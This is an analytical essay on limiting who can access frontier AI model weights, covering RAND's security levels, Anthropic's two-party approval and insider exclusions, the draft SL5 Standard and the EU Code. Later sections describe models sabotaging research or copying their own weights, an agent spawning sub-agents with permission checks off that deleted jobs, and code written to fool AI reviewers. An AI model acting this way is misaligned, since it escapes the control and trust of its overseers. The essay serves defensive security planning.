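RAND's account of how spies recruit people gives further reason to doubt that colleagues' risks of being recruited are independent. Recruiters rarely admit whom they work for, and they choose a story that suits the target's beliefs. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive might hear from a supposed journalist, while one who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might hear about a plan to slow it down. Colleagues often share such beliefs, so a story that persuades one may persuade another.

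Some recruiters begin by asking an employee for a small favor, such as copying one harmless file. Once the employee has broken a rule, the recruiter threatens to report it unless the employee does more. Managers who believe their staff would refuse a large bribe may therefore underestimate the risk.

The value of *p* may also depend on the size of the group. An attacker with $10 million can spend $100,000 on each of 100 people or $500,000 on each of 20, so cutting the list could make each remaining person a more likely target. But a developer can screen and protect 20 people more thoroughly than 100. SL5 includes physical protection and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, and providing these to hundreds of employees would be very expensive.

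Colleagues can also help by reporting worrying behavior. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 percent of cases, other people had noticed such behavior before the arrest. Noticing it helps only if someone reports it, so RAND wants staff to know what to look for and whom to tell.

A developer can also undercount *N* by leaving out administrators who could give themselves access. If 50 people are on the list and 30 such administrators are not, the chance that at least one person is compromised is 33 percent, not 22.

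Staff turnover has a similar effect. If a developer always gives 50 people access but replaces 20 of them every year, 110 people will have had access after three years. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised while they had access, the chance that at least one was compromised is about 42 percent. RAND's limits apply to how many people have access at one time, so a developer could comply with them and still expose its weights to many people by rotating staff.

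### Low tens or hundreds?

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless developers aggressively cut the number, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The risk calculation favors drastically cutting the number of people who can each take the weights alone, since even 20 such people leave a nearly one-in-ten risk of theft under a fairly modest assumption. But those who called such a cut infeasible also had a reasonable objection in 2024, when hundreds of people needed the weights and their tools often required full access. RAND's limits partly address both concerns by allowing only 20 people to copy the weights but letting 100 experiment on them through a connection too slow for stealing much.

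This compromise depends on output limits, which the experts also debated heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Employees at AI companies complained to Nevo's team about the related idea of allowing only approved code.

Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between staff and customers. A researcher reading results needs little data, but a popular chatbot sends out far more. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 12.5 gigabytes (100 billion bits) of text a day. SL4's suggested limit of 5 percent would let a one-terabyte model send out 50 gigabytes a year, which ChatGPT would have used up in four days. A developer could divide its customers among about 90 separate installations, each with its own limit, but an attacker who could collect data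 from all of them would face almost no limit. Output limits therefore look much more practical for a research server than for a public service.

The limits also depend on the weights staying large, and RAND warned that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A thief limited to one gigabyte a month could take a 10-gigabyte model in ten months, or a four-bit copy of it in two and a half.

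The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed mainly on the details of SL3, and disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some believed SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others believed no defense would seriously hinder the most capable states. Nevo rejected the most extreme views on both sides. He thought past breaches had clearly shown that standard industry practice was not enough, but he also knew of information that states had wanted and failed to get.

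## Anthropic: two-party authorization and the dispute over which insiders count

Anthropic consulted RAND's researchers before their study came out and drew on the study for its own rules. An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must now get a second person's approval. However, Anthropic no longer promises that its protections would stop a dishonest employee who can request that access.

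### From a recommendation to a policy

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post, recommended "two-party control" for advanced AI systems. Under this design, nobody has standing access to critical production systems, and employees ask a coworker for temporary access when they have a business reason. Anthropic compared this to the two keys that open the most secure vaults, and noted that large technology companies already worked this way. It wanted developers to apply the rule to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and thought even young companies without large budgets could do so.

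Anthropic also suggested that governments require such controls in their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Because many frontier developers rent computers from American cloud providers, Anthropic expected purchasing rules to affect the market much as a regulation would, but sooner.

Two months later Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment to match its protections to the dangers of its models. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own.

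At ASL-2, Anthropic (2023) committed to giving access to weights only to people whose jobs required it. At ASL-3, staff would use managed interfaces instead of downloading the weights. Anthropic would also require multi-party controls against insiders, tell employees that it monitored their use of weights, and have a dedicated team test its defenses against insiders. It promised to take these measures before training an ASL-3 model. It aimed to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states expensive. Anthropic deferred defending against about ten non-state groups with state-level resources to higher levels, but it did not exclude any employees from the attackers covered at ASL-3.

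When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it put the details of weight access in a separate list of plans that it called non-binding. The list, still on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), includes multi-party authorization and mandatory code review to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. Employees would get temporary access with as few permissions as possible, after using a hardware key, giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to weights, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

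By May 2025, the binding text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), contained only a general expectation that security would include access management and "weight access minimization and monitoring," along with encryption and other measures. Anthropic could probably have dropped two-party authorization without breaching the policy, as long as it limited access in some other way.

### The footnote of 14 May 2025

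On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

The footnote defines a basic insider as someone with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access. Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders, and said it would keep improving its protections as it prepared for higher levels.

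The distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders depends on the access a person can get, not on skill. A newly hired engineer who doesn't know how to hide a theft is a sophisticated insider if she can request four hours on a server that runs Claude, while a payroll clerk who is an expert hacker is a basic one.

The new wording no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights from an engineer who decided, without any state's involvement, to sell them to a criminal gang.

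Anthropic also excludes states that specifically target it, because it expects testing to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reason does not easily extend to employees, because an engineer could sell the weights to terrorists or post them on a public forum, as somebody did with LLaMA. The weights might then reach the people Anthropic is most worried about at ASL-3, namely individuals and small groups with basic technical training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

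### How an employee gets access to Claude's weights

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after changing the footnote. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections, though Anthropic had not established that it did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the approval system for weights.

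An employee who needs access to the weights first proves her identity with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person must then authorize the request when she makes it, so a colleague cannot give her blanket approval in advance. Her access expires automatically after a limited period. Like Google's and OpenAI's systems, Anthropic's combines multi-party authorization with just-in-time access.

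Anthropic expects that an attacker who takes over a single account will be less likely to reach the weights, and that attacks will be easier to notice because security staff will have less legitimate access to monitor.

Two-party authorization is one of more than 100 controls that Anthropic added for ASL-3. Several of the others make it harder to bypass. For instance, employees' computers run only approved software, which blocks simpler kinds of malware and so makes it harder for an attacker to take over both the requester's laptop and the approver's.

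Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing code in repositories that contain weights or security software. Some changes need additional reviews, every change needs a cryptographic signature, and a designated team owns each critical part. To save time, Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and recheck minor updates to changes that reviewers have already approved. An attacker might well hide malicious code in such an update, so the security of this process depends heavily on how Anthropic decides which updates are minor.

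Anthropic's most experimental control, in its own view, was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. The limit was still preliminary in May 2025, but Anthropic hoped eventually to set it low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would struggle to remove a model unnoticed. While working on the limit, the company had already had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. It thought it might someday have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

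Companies that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent protections, including multi-party code review, defenses against insiders, audit logs and an approval process for deploying models. Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. It had expected ASL-3 to require at least 5 percent.

Anthropic did not publish how many people can request access to the weights, how long access lasts, who can approve requests, or how often approvers refuse them. It also did not specify whether an approved employee can copy the files or only run programs on them, or whether there is an emergency route. Outsiders therefore lack most of the numbers they would need to judge the approval system, and cannot tell whether Anthropic is close to RAND's SL3 headcount limits.

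Anthropic has good reason to keep some of this secret. Spies could use a list of approvers to choose whom to recruit. A headcount would help an attacker much less, and it would let outsiders see whether the group was growing. Anthropic acknowledged that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so at least some existed when it announced the standard. In the launch announcement, it also promised to keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

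### How much the exclusion matters

Everyone who can request weights through the approval system is a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic therefore requires these employees to get a second person's approval, but does not claim that this or any of its other controls would stop them from stealing the weights.

How much this weakens the overall promise depends on how many people can request access. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who are all equally likely to try to steal the weights. An employee who cannot request access has to hack his way in and succeeds 2 percent of the time. One who can request access succeeds 30 percent of the time, by getting a false request past the approver. If *N* people can request access, their share of the total risk from insiders is

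0.3*N* / (0.3*N* + 0.02(1,000 − *N*))

| People who can request access | Share of insider risk that is out of scope |
|---|---|
| 20 | 23% |
| 50 | 44% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 87% |

The success rates are invented. If hacking worked 5 percent of the time instead of 2, the share for 300 people would fall to 72 percent and the share for 20 people to 11 percent. At either rate, excluding these employees matters fairly little at a company where very few people have access, and a great deal at one where access extends to the hundreds of people Nevo described.

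The exclusion also complicates Anthropic's promise, which still stands, to keep out criminal hackers. Hackers often break in through an employee's account. If that employee can request weights, the approver sees the same kind of request whether the hacker or the employee sent it, but Anthropic promises to stop only the hacker. A dishonest employee is probably harder to stop, because she can answer questions about her work and the approver may trust her. If criminal hackers bribe her instead of breaking into her account, it is unclear whether the policy applies, because they are in scope and she is not.

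### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

In November 2025 the head of an online forum on AI risk argued publicly that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Anthropic had promised to protect ASL-3 weights from corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host its models. It was running Claude in many Amazon and Google data centers and had just announced a partnership with Microsoft.

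The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could walk up to the machines, alter the access logs or divert a copy of the weights to another server. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a machine while it was running the model. He also pointed to an Anthropic paper on protecting models from whoever operates the hardware. Most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centers.

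The critic saw only about a 6 percent chance that, within a year, Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider it worth the risk to try to steal the weights, and he did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless. Others objected that such a theft would be a felony and that getting caught would cost the company far more than the weights were worth. He replied that companies sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on emissions tests. In any case, Anthropic had promised to withstand certain kinds of attacker, however unlikely they were to try.

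Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. He later told the critic that the May footnote answered the objection.

A second Anthropic employee also relied on the footnote and planned to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. He understood "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access, whoever employed them, and thought a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency supported him. He also defended the exclusion, arguing that people with authorized access are hard to defend against and that a company already has its own reasons to vet them and limit their number, so a further commitment would add relatively little. His main concern at ASL-3 was individuals and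 small groups of terrorists.

The critic answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic and had expected the excluded group to number perhaps 50 to 100. He estimated that the group numbered 2,000 or 3,000 under the broader definition.

The policy's text partly supports each side. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers, and that phrase would not normally include an Amazon technician. But the footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights," which the technician may well have.

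The second employee then said he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the footnote referred to systems instead. This helped the critic's argument, because very few people at a cloud company would have that authorization. The outcome of the dispute depends on which of three definitions Anthropic meant.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Does ASL-3 have to stop a cloud company's own espionage team? |
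|---|---|
| Anthropic employees with access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems | No, if the team has or can request such access |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights themselves | Yes, unless its members have that authorization |

If Anthropic does have to stop such a team, it matters how hard the weights would be to take. The second employee guessed that taking them would be quite difficult but was not confident. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

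NCC Group's finding is good evidence that the controls would stop a lone administrator trying to log in, but weaker evidence that they would stop a team that can take a server apart with its employer's help. The commenters never agreed on who counts as an insider or on whether Anthropic was meeting its standard.

### The policy and risk reports of 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has updated it several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is organized around industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions another document that also covers weight protection, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025.

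Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, came out in February. Anthropic said it had found the earlier lists of required controls too rigid. It kept the ASL-3 label to describe its stronger protections. Two-party authorization now appears in a list of ten notable controls, as a company practice rather than a requirement. A second employee must approve requests for weights and other sensitive resources. Anthropic withheld part of the control's description for safety reasons.

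Some of the other controls would make a stolen account less useful. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights. The systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a thief who copies an employee's login token should not be able to use it from their own computer. Another control prevents anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

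Anthropic also requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. This mainly hinders a thief who has stolen a login session but can't repeat the login. Legitimate users can log in again and continue, so the rule doesn't limit their access to one hour and would barely hinder a dishonest employee. Anthropic did not publish how long an approved request for weights lasts.

Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope. Anthropic wrote that stopping them, or states with advanced new attack methods, would take more security investment than it had made so far. It repeated the 2025 definition almost word for word and did not clarify whether a cloud company's staff can be insiders.

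The second report followed in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept the same exclusions and stated that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. Anthropic again listed ten controls, including two-party approval and hourly logins, but redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which, so readers cannot tell whether two-party approval has a known weakness.

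Anthropic also expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. It is adding computing capacity at several providers whose security varies in maturity, which is close to what the critic worried about. Stealing the weights is also becoming more attractive by comparison, because Anthropic is making it harder for outsiders to copy a model's abilities through ordinary use.

ai.rud.is describes an incident that involved an AI agent with an employee's access. The employee gave it an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. Because of some outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring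 record to confirm this. ai.rud.is does not mention weights in connection with the incident, but the same thing could happen with them. A colleague's approval is worth much less if the employee then hands the work to software that nobody is watching.

Anthropic's roadmap set a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. The target for a wider effort to harden its systems against theft is 1 July 2027. By May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It also thought its models might be able to automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, so the hardening could come too late for the first models that need it.

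Anthropic redacts the public version of its roadmap, partly to keep attackers from learning too much about its defenses, but gives all full-time employees the full version. The redactions may therefore hide weaknesses from outsiders but not from most insiders.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports. It can also approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A reviewer could check how many people can request weights, and whether that number is growing, without publishing the figure.

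### The contractors who used Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors had used one of its most capable models, Mythos Preview, without permission, though they did not obtain its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The flaw was in a data-collection platform, according to ai.rud.is, and the contractors' requests went through the vendors' systems rather than Anthropic's main service.

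Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Anthropic could do this because the contractors had only mediated access, which it could cut off, unlike a copy of the weights. Two-party authorization did not apply because the key let the contractors use the model without requesting its weights.

Anthropic responded quickly once it received a tip from outside, but the route had already been open for several weeks. A similar gap in the protection of weights could give a thief time to copy a whole model, even over a slow connection.

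## The SL5 Standard: vetting people and removing interactive access

Anthropic does not promise to stop a dishonest employee who can request its weights. To stop even an employee working for a powerful state, a developer would have to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, published a first draft of the requirements. Under the draft, nobody could freely write and run code on the machines that hold the weights, and anyone who entered the protected areas without an escort would need something like a government security clearance.

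### Who wrote it, and for when

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drew on about a hundred engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data-center companies, and on a separate group of senior executives, for *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and former security chiefs from Google DeepMind and the National Security Agency. They also note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents, so these acknowledgments don't mean that any developer has agreed to the requirements.

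The Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could then switch to it within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and new chips take years, so version 0.1 mostly covers work that has to start early. Lisa Thiergart now runs an organization that is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training program.

SL5 looks like an ambitious target. Security reviews have placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story of 4 December. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present path, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. The draft is intended mainly for developers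 approaching that capability.

The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls. Many NIST controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, control PE-2(3) restricts unescorted access to people with whatever clearance the organization chooses, and the draft fills in the blank with its own highest clearance. The online version, which the Task Force updated on 4 June, has 43 controls.

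The rules protect "covered models," meaning those above a capability threshold that the developer sets for itself. A developer could therefore comply fully with the draft while setting the threshold too high to cover a dangerous model.

### The Weight Enclave

The draft describes an outer zone, the SL5 Network, that contains one or more Weight Enclaves. The SL5 Network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, though it can link several of the developer's sites over encrypted lines. The enclaves hold the weights of covered models and every system that needs to read them, including those for training, inference and interpretability research. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may directly connect one enclave to another.

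Machines in an enclave run only programs on an approved list. A program gets onto the list by passing tests and receiving a cryptographic signature, which the AI chips check before they run it. The draft bans interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types code, looks at the result and decides what to type next.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, as in RAND's scheme. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure, but they want the limit low enough that copying a model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

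The rest of the SL5 Network is less strict. People and AI models can try out code there without a full human review, on confined machines with few privileges.

RAND's output limits worked badly for a popular chatbot because it sends out far too much text. The draft SL5 Standard avoids this problem by keeping public services off the SL5 Network. It expects that a developer close to automating its own research will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it. A developer that wanted to do both would need a second copy of the weights on machines connected to the internet, and a thief would presumably target that copy.

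### Who may write, review and sign

Larkfield's researcher wanted to know why a model got worse at arithmetic. Previously, she had four hours on a machine with one checkpoint and could run any code she liked. With a Weight Enclave, she would write her program in the outer network, perhaps try it on a less sensitive model, and submit it for testing and signing. The enclave would run the signed program and send back a small table of results.

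If she had a new question after seeing the table, she would need a new program and a new signature. Twenty attempts might take an afternoon with interactive access, but four working weeks if each signature took a day. Larkfield could speed this up by approving a general tool once and letting her change its settings, such as which layer of the model to examine.

Flexible tools can let someone extract the weights, as in RAND's example of a function that returns one weight at a time. Thiergart and colleagues call the general problem a composition attack, in which someone extracts data by combining individually permitted operations. They suggest making the chips check that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only larger blocks of code that the developer has verified as a whole. They do not yet know whether these methods are feasible for training or interpretability work.

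In this system, Larkfield's most important access list is now the people who can write, review or sign code for the enclave, or change the list of approved programs, rather than the people who can open the weight files.

Suppose ten people can sign, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that compromised signers could approve malicious code by themselves is about 4.9 percent if one signature is enough and about 0.1 percent if Larkfield requires two.

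A dishonest author might also deceive honest signers. If 200 people write code for the enclave, each with the same 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, and reviewers miss well-hidden malicious code 5 percent of the time, the chance that some gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.05)^200 ≈ 4.9%

This is about the same as the risk from ten people who can each sign alone. So once Larkfield requires two signatures, it would gain much more from better reviewing than from a shorter list of signers. Malicious code inside the enclave would still have to get the weights out through a very slow connection.

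The draft includes NIST's dual authorization control, with emphasis on operations involving covered models or the keys that protect them, but it does not specify how many people must sign a program. Signing code for an enclave surely belongs on a developer's list of operations that require dual authorization. For any operation on the weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with the highest clearance. The developer must enforce the rule technically, through split keys or approval software.

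### Five levels of clearance

A developer that follows the draft gives every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) to SenL-5 (custodians of the weights), based on the position's access to covered models and critical security systems. It reviews the levels every year and whenever a job changes significantly. A separate document defines the levels in detail.

The March text sets these requirements, with each level adding to the obligations of the one below.

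| Level | Screening | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background form | Keep secrets and accept monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Give notice of travel and acknowledge the dual-authorization rules |
| SenL-5 | The form and interviews | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

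The developer rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens to 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a job at a higher SenL or whose monitoring raises a concern. Monitoring at the lowest two levels consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while the developer intensively monitors what custodians do on the most restricted systems. It can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. New staff may get provisional access before their vetting is complete, but only with extra safeguards.

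Even thirteen months is more than twice the six-month interval that RAND called for from SL3 upward. The draft does not explain why people would be screened less often at its top level, though the monitoring may make up for some of the difference.

### Escorts and Red Zones

Every machine on the SL5 Network, and every place where people use the network, must be inside a "Red Zone," a hardened area modeled on the facilities where governments handle secret intelligence. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following a colleague in. Red Zones have no wireless devices and, generally, no windows.

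Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everybody else, including SenL-4 staff and outside repairers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the clearance levels. SenL-5 is meant for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. But researchers who never touch weights would also have to work in Red Zones, the only place they could use the SL5 Network. If Larkfield had 300 such researchers, it would have to give them all its highest clearance or have custodians escort them all day. With one escort for every five researchers, it would need 60 custodians on escort duty.

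The SL5 Task Force may have noticed the problem, since its June text on screening refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which are much smaller than Red Zones. But its *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to any Red Zone.

### Government clearance or private vetting

The background form in the March draft is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private parties may lawfully use, which exclude intelligence files. A foreign agency that spends years preparing a recruit can make the ordinary records look clean. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and therefore consider dual authorization especially important.

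By June the SL5 Task Force had rewritten this control. *Personnel Screening* no longer mentions the SF-86 and describes two routes, both still in development. In a formal partnership, the government would use its existing powers to investigate and clear the developer's staff, and its own schedule for repeat investigations would replace the 13-to-18-month intervals. The Task Force considers this the stronger route, but the government would have to agree to take part and might need new legal authority. The private route is the SenL system, which a developer can run alone, though government information would help greatly.

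Some outsiders also want the government to do more. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to the companies. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program with personnel security as one of its five parts. The case for government vetting is strong at SenL-5, where the likely adversary is a foreign intelligence service, but much weaker for employees with only ordinary corporate access.

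Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. A candidate who grew up abroad may have few records an American company can check, and asking the authorities there could alert the state the company is worried about. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based vetting would let American developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. This seems realistic for most jobs, but for the few custodian posts, a developer might still have to turn down someone whose history nobody can verify, even with no evidence against them.

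Privacy law could also restrict the monitoring. The draft identifies possible obstacles in California's laws on personal data and background reports, and in Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints. California's laws matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

The draft lets the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the facilities, but it also leaves open whether this would provide meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

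### AI models as insiders

The draft also treats AI models as a possible insider threat. A model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights to another machine if an attacker has compromised it or if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Version 0.1 contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models, because defenses against states are expected to provide much of the protection needed against them. The limit on outgoing data applies whether a person or a model sends it. A model in an enclave also cannot run code there that it has just written, because the code is unsigned. The draft requires shielded racks, partly because an advanced model might be able to send covert signals through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

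The sensitivity levels, however, apply to jobs that people hold, and the draft has no equivalent for models. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues found a similar gap in US government rules, most of which define an insider as a person or personnel (*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, 2026). They recommend testing each model adversarially for its job, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behavior would disqualify it from access.

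Pistillo and colleagues consider the insider risk from models in government agencies "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Their evidence includes experiments in which models sabotaged work, lied or tried to copy themselves. They acknowledge that models may not behave the same way once deployed as they do in controlled tests.

The draft calls models a "distinct form of insider threat," which seems more accurate than comparing them with people. A developer can test a model with thousands of staged temptations before giving it access, which it could not do with an engineer, and a model has no family for an attacker to threaten. But copies of one model share the same flaws, unlike a team of engineers, so a single malicious document might mislead them all.

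### Headcounts when agents do the work

The draft sets no headcount limit, and RAND's limits count only people. AI agents often act under the credentials of the employees who start them. If 20 Larkfield engineers have permission to copy weights and each runs 50 agents a day under their own credentials, 1,000 agents a day also have that permission, but the access list shows only the 20 engineers.

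The limit would still be useful because it caps the number of people a spy could bribe or threaten, but those people could start any number of agent sessions, and an agent could go wrong in any of them. The America First Policy Institute lists hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent, among the security problems that hold back the use of agents. Suppose this happens in one session out of 100,000. If each of the 20 engineers starts one session on each of 250 working days, the chance of at least one hijacking in the year is about 5 percent. If each starts 50 sessions a day, the chance is about 92 percent.

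Larkfield should therefore give each agent its own identity, which expires at a fixed time and has fewer permissions than the engineer who started the agent. It should count these identities alongside the people on its access list, and few if any agents should be able to read or copy weights.

The draft moves in this direction by having AI-written experiments run outside the enclaves. For example, it suggests that a powerful model in an enclave could send out only a short plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the outer network would carry out. This would also use very little of the enclave's outgoing data allowance.

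### An AI as the second approver

Agents can write code faster than people can review it, so developers will be tempted to let AI approve it as well. NIST's dual authorization control calls for two authorized individuals, which most naturally means people. For operations on weights, the SL5 draft requires one of the two to be a custodian. Custodians must be interviewed and accept restrictions on their later employment, so that approver must be human. The draft does not explicitly rule out software as the other approver.

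There are good arguments for using AI reviewers. They can read the thousandth request of the day as carefully as the first, and they owe no favors to colleagues. Anthropic already has Claude help review routine code changes. The draft relies on software to screen incoming data, and people examine all or a sample of what the software flags.

But the draft also warns that attackers may write code designed to fool AI reviewers, and it appears to expect humans to fully review anything that runs in an enclave. If the same model wrote and reviewed the code, both copies might make the same mistake, as Citibank's three approvers did.

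Suppose a human reviewer misses 10 percent of malicious changes. An AI reviewer normally misses only 2 percent, but an attacker who has studied it can get half of them through. If Larkfield replaced the human with the AI, this attacker's chance of success would rise from 10 percent to 50 percent. Requiring approval from both would lower it to 5 percent, assuming the reviewers' mistakes are independent. An AI reviewer is therefore most useful as an additional check that can block a request, with two people still required to approve it.

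## What laws and other developers' frameworks require

The SL5 draft binds only developers who choose to adopt it. Governments have begun to regulate how developers protect weights, but their rules are much less specific about staff than the draft is. The European Union has the most detailed of these rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity.

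### The EU Code of Practice

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk," roughly those capable of causing harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

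An appendix to the chapter lists security measures. Five of them bear directly on which people can reach the weights.

| Subject | What the Code requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Explicitly authorize only the people and software that need access, and enforce this with multi-factor authentication | Who approves, and whether one approver is enough |
| Review | Check the authorizations at least every six months | Whether access expires between checks |
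| Headcount | Limit the number of people with "non-hardened" access | The number |
| Screening | Run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, read or write access | How deep the checks go, and whether to repeat them |
| Testing | Periodically test the integrity of staff | The kind of test and how often |

Hardened access means using the weights through a copy-resistant interface like those RAND proposed, so the headcount limit covers engineers who can open the weight files but not researchers who can only send prompts. RAND makes nearly the same distinction but gives numbers. Without a number, a developer that let 400 people open the files could argue that it had limited the headcount, provided it had refused at least one person.

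The screening rule is better drafted because it also covers administrators who could read or change the systems that manage access to the weights.

Six months between checks is long enough for unneeded permissions to build up. Suppose 50 people at Larkfield need to read the weights, and each year 20 of them move to other work and are replaced. If Larkfield removes old permissions only at the six-monthly check, those 20 keep access for an average of three months too long, so at any given time about five people can read the weights without needing to. Monthly checks would cut this to about one person, and permissions that expired after four hours would cut it almost to zero.

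The appendix also calls for a registry of every device and location that stores weights, with alerts when anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage. A registry would help a developer avoid losing track of a checkpoint the way the Air Force lost track of warheads at Minot.

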